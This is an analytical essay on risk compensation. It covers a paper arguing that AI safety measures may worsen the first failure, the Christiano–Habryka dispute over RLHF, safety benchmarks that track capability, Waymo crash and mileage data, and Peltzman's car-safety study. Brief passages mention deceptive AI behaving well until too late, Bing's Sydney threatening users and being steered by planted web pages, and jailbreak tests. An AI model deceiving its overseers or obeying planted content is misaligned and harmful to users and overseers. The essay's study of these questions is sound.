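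1. A safety failure will occur. The paper suggests defining this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

Suppose AI becomes 20% more powerful each year, and the harm from a failure grows at the same rate. If the chance of failure is 50% a year, the expected harm from the first failure is 1.25 times what a failure would cause today. Halving the yearly chance to 25% raises that figure to 2.5, because the first failure tends to come later, when AI is more powerful. It follows that we should not provide the safety measures. The argument does not apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because they do not become more dangerous over time.

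Cappelen and colleagues consider several replies. Optimists reject the first premise and hope that safety will improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety depends on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can be. Safety also gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, whereas causing damage takes no precision. Even if powerful AI helped with safety as much as it added to the danger, the balance would fluctuate, and a single bad period could be disastrous.

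Another reply challenges the second premise by proposing to make failures less harmful, as a net would for a falling climber. The paper objects that the same limits apply to these measures, that undoing harm is usually harder than preventing it, and that the measures might delay failure. It concedes that handholds might be a good idea, because they would make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down.

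The remaining replies, which the paper calls holism, concern more than the first failure. People might learn from that failure, or AI's benefits might outweigh it. A catastrophe might also be coming anyway, in which case preventing smaller disasters would still save lives. Suppose a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times deadlier, but 2,000 more people live. The paper responds that nobody can be certain an AI catastrophe will happen, and that apparent safety could attract funding and make the catastrophe happen sooner.

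It also claims that if the argument holds for one climb, it holds for every later climb. This is its weakest step, because a climber who falls starts again from the ground, while the industry keeps its capabilities after an AI accident. If AI keeps growing by 20% a year whatever happens, halving the yearly chance of failure halves the expected harm over any period, even though the first failure is worse on average. The argument works only if an early failure stops or slows that growth.

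In a later paper, Cappelen, John Hawthorne and Simon Goldstein proposed that this might happen if people used AI accidents as warnings to win support for a ban on dangerous AI research. Published criticism has concentrated on this later work. In *Automation and its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come or may prove unnecessary. They also doubt that the strategy would work, because companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, a huge one might come too late, and a deceptive system might give no warning. Sterri and Skjelbred favor a ban, but would rather build support for it from anger over lost jobs.

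Svarc's *Defending Alignment* (2025) disputes a more basic claim in the later paper, that extremely powerful AI systems will come into destructive conflict with humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied by defending their doubts about alignment, including their view that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones.

The climber example also treats safety as whatever lets the climber keep going. A reader in a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *AI safety a climb to armageddon*, objected that the main safety measure some advocates want is to pause or halt development, which is the equivalent of the climber coming down.

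### Are AI companies holding back?

A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* made the most direct objection to applying the idea to AI. Compensation requires what the commenter called "meaningful restraint", but the commenter saw no sign of it among AI developers and thought the world might continue at full speed until "death or glory". If so, developers are already at the cap and have no restraint to relax, so safety work is simply good.

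Trammell largely agreed about the present. In 2024 he thought even the most advanced systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous, so developers were holding back very little out of fear of harm. But he thought there was a good chance this would change once systems offered enormous rewards along with large risks.

Events in 2026 weaken the objection. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, though each company could have sold its system. Anthropic then released Fable 5 when it thought its safeguards were ready, as the single-lab model would predict.

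But this restraint was limited. Both companies had already trained the models, so they were holding back deployment, not development. Anthropic's safeguards also probably brought public access forward by only months, which allows for less compensation than if the model would otherwise have stayed private for good. And developers were already selling ordinary chatbots and coding assistants to almost anyone who would pay. For those products the objection still largely holds, and better safeguards should mostly reduce harm, at least as far as the developer's own response goes. Compensation is a more serious worry when safeguards determine whether a company releases a model it has been holding back.

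The commenter also made a point that still holds after the events of 2026. Even if developers restrain themselves, the one that most underestimates the danger may go ahead alone. Much technical safety work helps people agree on how large the risks are, which makes such an outlier less likely. Trammell welcomed this point and suggested using evaluations to correct a developer that thinks its system is safer than it is. Unlike a safeguard, which gives the developer a reason to raise C, an evaluation that uncovers a danger gives it a reason to lower C.

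## Training from human feedback, safety benchmarks and the spread of chatbots

Trammell thought that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) might have made some AI labs more willing to release their systems. Researchers who worried about losing control of advanced AI did much of the early work on RLHF, which then helped turn language models into products that more than a billion people use. Whether it lowered total harm depends largely on how many of those people would have used such products without it.

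### From text predictor to assistant

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. If someone asks it a question at this stage, it may answer, or it may carry on with more questions, as a web page might. RLHF usually changes this in three steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. This step is called supervised fine-tuning.
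2. The model writes several answers to each new request, and people say which they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences.
3. The language model answers many more requests, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

People mostly prefer answers that are relevant, polite and correct, and customers will pay for the same qualities. Smaller models also cost less to run, and when OpenAI published InstructGPT, an early model trained from human feedback, the blog post *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* noted that the model performed as well as one about a hundred times its size.

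Predictable politeness also mattered to the spread of chatbots. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of launch, after users led it to post racist messages. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, credits RLHF with a "crucial role" in the launch of ChatGPT because it made the chatbot far more polite than its predecessors, a change that users, governments and the media welcomed. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* observes that OpenAI and Anthropic are building products that have to sell, and questions whether alignment methods developed under that pressure are suited to preventing catastrophe.

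ChatGPT came out in November 2022. It had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million by October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*. In September 2026 OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the company's total weekly users at 1.2 billion.

### Christiano's defence

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until he left at the start of 2021. Two months after ChatGPT's launch, he explained in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) why he still stood behind that work.

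He never expected RLHF to be enough. People often cannot judge the consequences of an AI system's actions, and a deceptive system might behave well until it was too late to correct. But more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other before a human judge, also learn from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought training on such judgements was impractical. He wanted to get the basic version working so that people could study its real failures. He also thought it was hard to interest anyone in the flaws of a method nobody had built.

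Christiano responded to the charge that RLHF hastened dangerous AI by making it profitable, saying that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line". He argued that imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that other developers would have adopted RLHF once it became valuable. He guessed that his work at OpenAI, including early language model training, had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was doing it and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of three years is about three days.

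He also doubted that delay would help much. He compared delaying AI by avoiding RLHF to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones. Without RLHF, people would underestimate AI for longer, then invest more abruptly when they discovered what it could do. He expected most effective safety work to happen once systems were close to being dangerous, and thought a sudden rush at that point would cancel most of the benefit of waiting.

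Another objection was that RLHF covers up problems and creates a false sense of security. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without it, and that a developer who lacked RLHF would use a cruder fix rather than a deeper one. He did not defend all work on RLHF, and wrote that such research needs an argument that it addresses important failures.

### The ten-billion-dollar estimate

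Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made the main criticism in the comments on Christiano's post. He thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the model OpenAI had released in 2020. He also thought ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, by raising OpenAI's valuation and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF.

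Christiano thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to the public and made it easy to try, at a time when few people realised how far language models had come. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. In his view, the gap between what models could do and what people thought they could do was going to close "sooner or later", probably at the release of GPT-4 if not before. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT.

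He also objected that if every important event in AI received this much credit, the effects would add up to far more than the total. Habryka then explained that he had put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, assumed that it could vary by half from year to year, and attributed half of that variation to how well products did. Product success therefore accounted for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation, and $10 billion was 8% to 20% of that. Another commenter pointed out that separate effects need not sum to the total, since two founders who could not have started a company without each other can each claim all of its impact.

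Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was counting investment, he said he would probably accept an increase of $10 billion, or 2% to 5%. They still disagreed about how much time the ChatGPT release had taken off the path to powerful AI. Christiano guessed that without the release, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly into advanced AI and feared that a race between two giant companies would be hard to regulate. A commenter replied that giants often welcome regulation that burdens smaller rivals. If RLHF deserves half the credit, Habryka's figures imply that it saved AI developers one or two months.

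### Models with and without RLHF

OpenAI had released two models that come close to a controlled comparison. It trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning, and text-davinci-003 with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen head-to-head tests in which the difference was real but modest. However, text-davinci-002 had already learned from answers that human reviewers rated highly, so the comparison isolates only the last step of RLHF. Text-davinci-003 may also have started from different data.

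Users disagreed about how much ChatGPT improved on earlier models. One commenter, who had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 with poor results, found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation on the day it came out. Another thought ChatGPT was about as good as text-davinci-003 and more annoying. If the second commenter is right, the free chat window explains much of the excitement, although text-davinci-003 had been out for only a few days and had little time to become famous by itself.

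In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, insulted and threatened users. The pseudonymous writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took this as evidence that supervised training gave a product nobody could sell. But Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not, which suggests that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Sydney could also search the web, and users were planting pages there to steer it.

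The Sydney episode exposes a weakness in the davinci comparison. Average scores on ordinary questions are a poor guide to how a chatbot behaves when people are trying to embarrass its maker. One commenter on Christiano's post guessed that RLHF improves good answers only slightly but prevents many more bad ones, and that companies base release decisions largely on the bad ones. If so, RLHF affected exposure in the same way as the safeguards on Fable 5, by removing a reason not to release.

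How much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success is a matter of judgement, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Christiano was confident that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have produced something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have been persuaded not to. He added that the only other lab to have set up RLHF was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues more generally that markets are not efficient enough to guarantee that somebody else will do the work soon.

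How much RLHF had to reduce the harm per session to avoid increasing total harm depends on how many users supervised training would have attracted. If supervised training would have attracted 90% as many, RLHF needed to make each session only 10% less harmful than supervised training would have, and it probably did. If supervised training would have attracted half as many, RLHF needed to halve the harm per session. These figures cover everyday harms and leave out the effect on the pace of AI development, which Habryka and Christiano were arguing about.

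Christiano himself pointed out a weakness in his argument for the benefits of RLHF research. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small models, but he underestimated the size needed by about two orders of magnitude. Most of the follow-up research had to wait for larger models, so safety researchers could have waited too and let others develop RLHF when it became profitable.

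In his 2025 essay, Nielsen concluded from the exchange that alignment techniques will continue to speed up AI because they keep ever more powerful systems acceptable to customers and governments. He calls this "market-supplied safety", which companies fund because it sells. Safety work that doesn't sell, such as stopping dangerous technologies from spreading, gets too little funding. Militaries and criminals can also adapt the same training methods to build systems with fewer restraints. Nielsen accepts that alignment work reduces some risks, and his objection is strongest for readers who share his view that the main danger is how much power AI gives people, whoever controls it.

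### Reporting the side effects

A few months before ChatGPT appeared, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposed a way to keep safety research from accidentally speeding up AI. The paper used the term "capabilities externalities" for improvements in general ability that are a side effect of safety work. One of its examples was training on users' preferences. Users prefer smarter models, so training a model to please them partly trains it to be smarter.

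They asked researchers to report how much any new safety method improves both a safety measure, such as detecting unusual inputs, and standard measures of general ability, such as accuracy at recognising images. A method improves the balance if it raises safety by more than the gain in ability alone would have. The most cautious researchers would choose methods that leave general ability almost unchanged.

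Hendrycks and Mazeika considered the argument that safety researchers have to help build more capable systems because some safety problems appear only in those systems. They answered that many other safety problems are neglected, while work on capabilities is not, and that safety researchers can use whatever the rest of the field produces. They also discussed the concern that safety work creates a false perception of safety and leads to earlier deployment. In 2022 they thought this was mostly a concern for the future, since many companies had no credible safety effort.

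The stronger reply in Christiano's post is that safety researchers who avoid every problem whose solution would make AI more useful may end up doing no engineering, and then lack the skill to put their own ideas into practice. Getting a system to do what people want is both the purpose of alignment and most of what makes the system worth buying. Developers may never adopt a method that has no commercial value.

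The proposed measurements would also have missed much of RLHF's effect. If OpenAI had measured and reported how RLHF changed scores on standard tests of ability, it might well have found the modest gain that Christiano described, and the report would have looked reassuring. But RLHF affected exposure by making models more polite and easier to use, which tests of accuracy do not measure.

### Which safety tests track capability

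*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) applied the same concern to safety benchmarks. If a safety score rises whenever a model gets more capable, a developer can train a larger model and announce progress on safety.

They first built a capability score from the results of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning, including school mathematics and medical exam questions. They put all the test results on the same scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that varied most across the models. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the results. It ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for a large Mistral model.

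Next, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 100% if the orders are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety test that correlates about as strongly with capability is hardly distinct from a capability test. They treated anything below 40% as low. In the table, a higher score on a test always means a safer model.

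| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
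| GCG | Resists computer-generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids ruthless behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not echo the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the tests Ren and colleagues examined correlated closely with capability. They included QuALITY because researchers use it to study how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure how much people like a model's answers, which is also what RLHF trains for, and Ren and colleagues concluded that they are poor evidence of safety. On some other tests, more capable models did worse because they were more sycophantic and knew more about weapons.

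The choice of formula could matter as much as the choice of subject. A calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, the root mean squared calibration error, had only 20.1%. The Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration error and a term that shrinks as a confident model becomes more accurate. If one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, where lower is better.

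A safety score that correlates closely with capability can still reflect a real improvement. If larger models repeat fewer misconceptions, users receive fewer false answers, and that part of the risk per use falls. But the developer would have made the model larger anyway, so the higher score is not evidence that safety work achieved anything. The same growth in capability also made the model more useful for weapons. Ren and colleagues recommended that new safety tests be published with their correlation with capability, and that developers stop presenting closely correlated scores as safety progress. They named Google DeepMind, which had cited a version of the bias test BBQ with a correlation of 76.8%, although the test's creators had meant that version only as a comparison.

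Correlations across models cannot show whether a given safety method works. A researcher can test this by comparing one model's results with and without the method, and even the Brier score may then be informative. Ren and colleagues agreed, but thought that researchers tend to stop making such comparisons once a test becomes popular and a bigger model is the easiest way to raise the score.

### Later audits of safety tests

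Two studies from 2026 support part of the 2024 result and complicate the rest. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and kept 48 for the main analysis. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability tests than to other tests with the same label. Scores for privacy and unsafe behaviour got worse as capability rose.

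The finding on bias is less favourable than in 2024, when most bias tests looked distinct from capability. BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model may get this wrong because of prejudice or poor reasoning. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report with a new commercial model.

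There was better evidence that tests of refusal and over-refusal measured something distinct from capability. Models that declined more harmful requests also tended to decline more harmless ones, and one over-refusal test, OR-Bench, was clearly closer to other over-refusal tests than to any type of capability test. Labels were of little use for the other tests, where whether two tests used the same scoring format predicted how similarly they ranked models better than whether they claimed to measure the same thing.

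In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four tests for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The headline score on R-Judge correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly labeled safe correlated at only 0.16. So whether R-Judge appears to measure capability depends on which number the developer reports.

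The headline score, F1, is also easy to game. It combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1+π). In R-Judge π is 0.527, so that program scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

Small samples misled Wang and colleagues at first. The 0.16 correlation had been 0.85 with nine models. With seven, models that were good at recognising harmless records seemed worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but the relationship vanished with eighteen. The 2024 correlations are based on 26 chat models, so the very high and very low correlations are probably sound, but those near the 40% line could easily cross it with a different set of models.

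Three of the four tests covered the same eighteen models but ranked them differently. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least capable, had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The score does not count refusals separately, so a model can do well because it is too weak to finish the task. On R-Judge, the same model labelled 96% of harmless records as unsafe.

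## Driverless taxis: lower crash rates and more miles

Chatbot developers have no count of the injuries their products cause or prevent. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, comes close to having one because US rules require it to report its crashes and it chooses to publish its mileage. Its cars injure people so much less often per mile than human drivers do that total injuries have very probably fallen, even if much of the travel would not otherwise have happened.

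### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo counted 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. That is about 180 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had just over 1,000. Crashes with serious injuries were down 95%, to about 3, compared with the 58 Waymo would expect from human drivers. The cars have not yet driven far enough for a reliable comparison of deaths.

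The human crash rate covers all passenger vehicles on surface streets in the areas where Waymo operates, so it includes drunk and tired drivers. Waymo's researchers gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. They also raised the human count of injury crashes, because an estimated 32% are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. Little of the gap is due to Waymo's cars being newer. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

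Waymo did the main analysis itself, but it published the methods in peer-reviewed journals, and the crash reports are public. The comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and none of the cities gets much snow. Analysts also caution that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and leaves out minor scrapes that a human driver would not report. IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The 68% figure is based on only 64 Waymo crashes, and the results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in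 Austin, where the sample was small.

IIHS president David Harkey concluded that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that federal data were too poor to continuously monitor a large expansion. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage. Waymo's rivals don't disclose their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

### Permits and growth

Waymo gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. Fortune reported more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, when the company operated in 15 metropolitan areas. EVMagz put Waymo's total driverless mileage at 96 million miles in June 2025, and that total almost tripled in the next twelve months.

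The safety record helped Waymo and its supporters argue for this growth. In August 2026, California cleared the company to carry passengers in 18 counties. Waymo responded by citing 94% fewer serious-injury collisions over 220 million miles (Maxwell, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*, 2026). The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) had received 29 letters of support, from groups including Mothers Against Drunk Driving and several chambers of commerce. Supporters described benefits that included fewer collisions and deaths (CPUC, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

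It is harder to tell how much the record influenced officials. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars pose an "unreasonable risk" on the road, and CPUC staff then check the company's plan for protecting passengers. Neither test, as the commission describes them, covers how much extra driving the service will create. When Waymo applied to expand to Los Angeles in 2024, San Francisco's county transportation authority wanted the commission to collect more data and approve expansion only in steps. In CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0002* (2024), staff replied that these questions were outside their authority.

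A bad safety record can stop a robotaxi company. Cruise, a Waymo rival owned by General Motors, lost its California driverless permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. Waymo probably would not have grown as it did with a similar record, so a good part of its mileage depends on people believing its cars are safe.

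### How much of the driving is new

Suppose a share s of Waymo's miles replaces miles that people would otherwise have driven. In each million miles, its cars have 0.67 injury crashes and prevent 3.77 × s. Total injury crashes therefore rise only if

s < 0.67/3.77 ≈ 18%.

The threshold varies between cities, mainly because human crash rates do.

| Area | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Share of Waymo miles that must replace human driving |
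|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 10% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 13% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 16% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 29% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 35% |
| All five | 0.67 | 3.77 | 18% |

Injury crashes increase if more than 82% of Waymo's own miles are new travel. Waymo wrongly says they would increase only if its service raised overall travel by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic. If people in a city drive 1 billion miles a year and Waymo then drives 10 million, of which 9 million are new, overall travel grows by just 0.9%. But Waymo's cars have 6.7 injury crashes and prevent only 3.8 by replacing 1 million human-driven miles, so the total rises.

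The threshold also depends on whose driving the cars replace. Many passengers would presumably have taken a taxi or an Uber, and no public data are good enough to compare Waymo with those drivers. If taxi and Uber drivers crash half as often as the average driver, the threshold doubles to about 36%.

Waymo's safety data do not include what its passengers would have done otherwise, but research on ordinary ride-hailing gives some idea. In *The impact of ride-hailing on vehicle miles traveled*, Henao and Marshall (2019) used trips Henao drove for Uber and Lyft around Denver and a survey of his passengers. They estimated that ride-hailing produced about 83% more miles than the driving it replaced, partly because drivers travel empty between passengers and partly because some passengers would have walked, taken the bus or stayed at home. If driverless taxis followed the same pattern, about 54%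 of their miles would replace other driving, which is three times Waymo's threshold.

New travel still greatly reduces the benefit. Waymo's estimate of 841 prevented injury crashes assumes that people would otherwise have driven all of its miles. With the Denver pattern, the estimate falls to about 375.

A self-driving car that a family owns might increase travel, since it could run errands by itself. In *Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles* (2018), Harb, Xiao and colleagues imitated such a car by giving 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area a free chauffeur for up to 60 hours in a week. The participants could send the chauffeur out alone, and their car mileage rose by 83%. In a later trial with 43 households around Sacramento, Harb and colleagues measured a 60% increase. More than half of the extra miles came from trips with only the chauffeur in the car, and the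 households' use of public transport fell by 70%.

These trials were small and short, and people may use a free chauffeur more when they know the service will end in a few days. Taxi passengers also pay for each trip, so the results probably overstate how much new travel Waymo causes. Even if a household drove 60% more, at Waymo's injury rate it would be in 72% fewer injury crashes than before.

### Releasing cars that are only slightly safer

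The same extra travel would be a serious problem for a car only a little safer than a human driver. Kalra and Groves (2017) argued for releasing such cars in *The Enemy of Good*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They compared allowing driverless cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They tested hundreds of assumptions about how quickly the cars would improve and spread. Early release saved more lives in nearly all the short-term comparisons and in every long-term one, where the difference was sometimes more than half a million lives.

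The reasoning is that people keep dying in ordinary crashes while a developer perfects its cars, and that cars already in use can keep improving. Waymo cites the study to explain why it does not wait for perfection. The argument is much weaker if developers can learn nearly as much by testing with safety drivers, or if early deaths turn the public against the technology and delay safer cars.

If driverless cars cut risk per mile by 10%, about 11% more travel would cancel the benefit. If owners drove 60% more, as in Sacramento, a car that was 10% safer would raise their total harm by 44%, and it would have to be 37.5% safer just to leave the total unchanged. Releasing cars when they are only 10% safer could still save lives in the long run, but only if it led to much safer cars soon enough to make up for the extra deaths at the start. Waymo's experience doesn't show whether this would happen,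 because its cars were already far more than 10% safer in the years that IIHS studied.

### The Autosteer figure

All these calculations need reliable mileage data. In January 2017 the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), closed an investigation prompted by a fatal crash in a Tesla using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise at all times. NHTSA reported that Teslas crashed almost 40% less often after the company installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane. Tesla cited the figure to defend Autopilot.

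Quality Control Systems, a small statistics firm, sued for the data and published a reanalysis in 2019. Mileage records were incomplete for most of the 43,781 cars. NHTSA's method left out many of the miles people drove before they had Autosteer, which inflated the earlier crash rate. Among the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate rose by 59%. The reanalysis left no sound basis for the 40% claim, but it isn't good evidence that Autosteer was dangerous, since those cars may have been unusual and the data did not show whether the system was on at the time of a crash.

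NHTSA said in 2018 that it had not assessed how effective Autosteer was. In April 2024, after reviewing hundreds of Autopilot crashes, it described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. It also opened an inquiry into whether Tesla's recall of more than two million cars had fixed the problem. IIHS warns that people who supervise such systems tire of watching the road and many trust the technology too much. Nobody knows how many drivers relied on Autopilot more because of the 40% figure, but any who did were responding to hollow assurance.

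### When the evidence got worse

California's regulators approved paid Waymo rides on freeways in March 2024, according to Axios' *Waymo receives approval to operate on San Francisco freeways* (2024). In May 2026, several Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones. The company suspended freeway rides and in June recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles, according to Miller's *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (2026). It began returning cars to freeways on 29 July, after changing its software. The CPUC approved the 18-county expansion about two weeks later.

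The cars then had another eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Another car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past police who were deliberately slowing the traffic.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until the company demonstrates an effective fix. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. By the end of the month it had no permanent fix for the problem with closed lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

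The DMV therefore did restrict Waymo's permission when the evidence worsened. It acted within days, before anyone was hurt, and left service on city streets alone. But this was the second time in six months that the cars had shown the same fault. They had returned to freeways on the assurance of a software change in July, and that assurance was at least partly unfounded.

The ban may not lower total harm, because some passengers will now make the same freeway trips with human drivers. Waymo's 82% figure covers only surface streets, so it can't be used to compare the two on freeways. Human drivers also crash less often per mile on freeways than on surface streets, so Waymo needs a lower crash rate there to be safer than they are.

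Waymo also updated its software in late 2025 to keep its cars from passing stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the known violations happened after the company said the fix was in place, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had failed.

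## Seat belts, anti-lock brakes and driver behaviour

Economists have argued for fifty years about whether people drive less carefully in safer cars. The most famous study concluded that they do, enough to cancel the whole safety benefit. Later evidence mostly contradicts that conclusion for seat belts, but it may be nearly true of anti-lock brakes and some racing drivers.

The offset is the share of an expected safety gain that disappears because people change their behaviour. Suppose a device is expected to halve the risk per mile, but drivers offset a third of the gain. The risk per mile then falls by only 33%, and the break-even growth in driving drops from 100% to 50%.

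### Peltzman's study of car safety rules

In the mid to late 1960s the US government made several safety features compulsory, including seat belts for all occupants, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman objected that these studies ignored the safety that buyers would have demanded anyway and how drivers respond to protection.

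Peltzman's driver wants to arrive both quickly and unhurt, and must give up some of one to get more of the other. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, set out a version of this model. Leaving aside income and the price of the device, the driver chooses a speed s to maximise

V(s) − P(s) × L,

where V(s) is the value of going faster, P(s) is the chance of an accident that causes injury, and L is what the injury costs the driver. Suppose that driving 5 mph faster would save 50 cents' worth of time on a trip but add 60 cents to the expected cost of injury. The driver keeps to the lower speed. If a seat belt halves the cost of an injury, the extra speed costs only 30 cents, so the driver speeds up. The theory doesn't say whether the driver ends up safer than before. But pedestrians are in more danger, because the belt does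 nothing for them.

Peltzman fitted equations to national death rates over time and also compared states. He concluded that the offsets were "virtually complete" and that the rules had saved some car occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal crashes, the pattern the model predicts. His *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), written for the American Enterprise Institute, made the milder claim that the evidence was "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

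National death rates change for many reasons, and Peltzman's result depended on predicting what they would have been without the rules. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed his equations and found them too unstable to make that prediction. It also objected that some of his variables were arbitrary or correlated with one another, and that his comparisons between states did not match his results over time.

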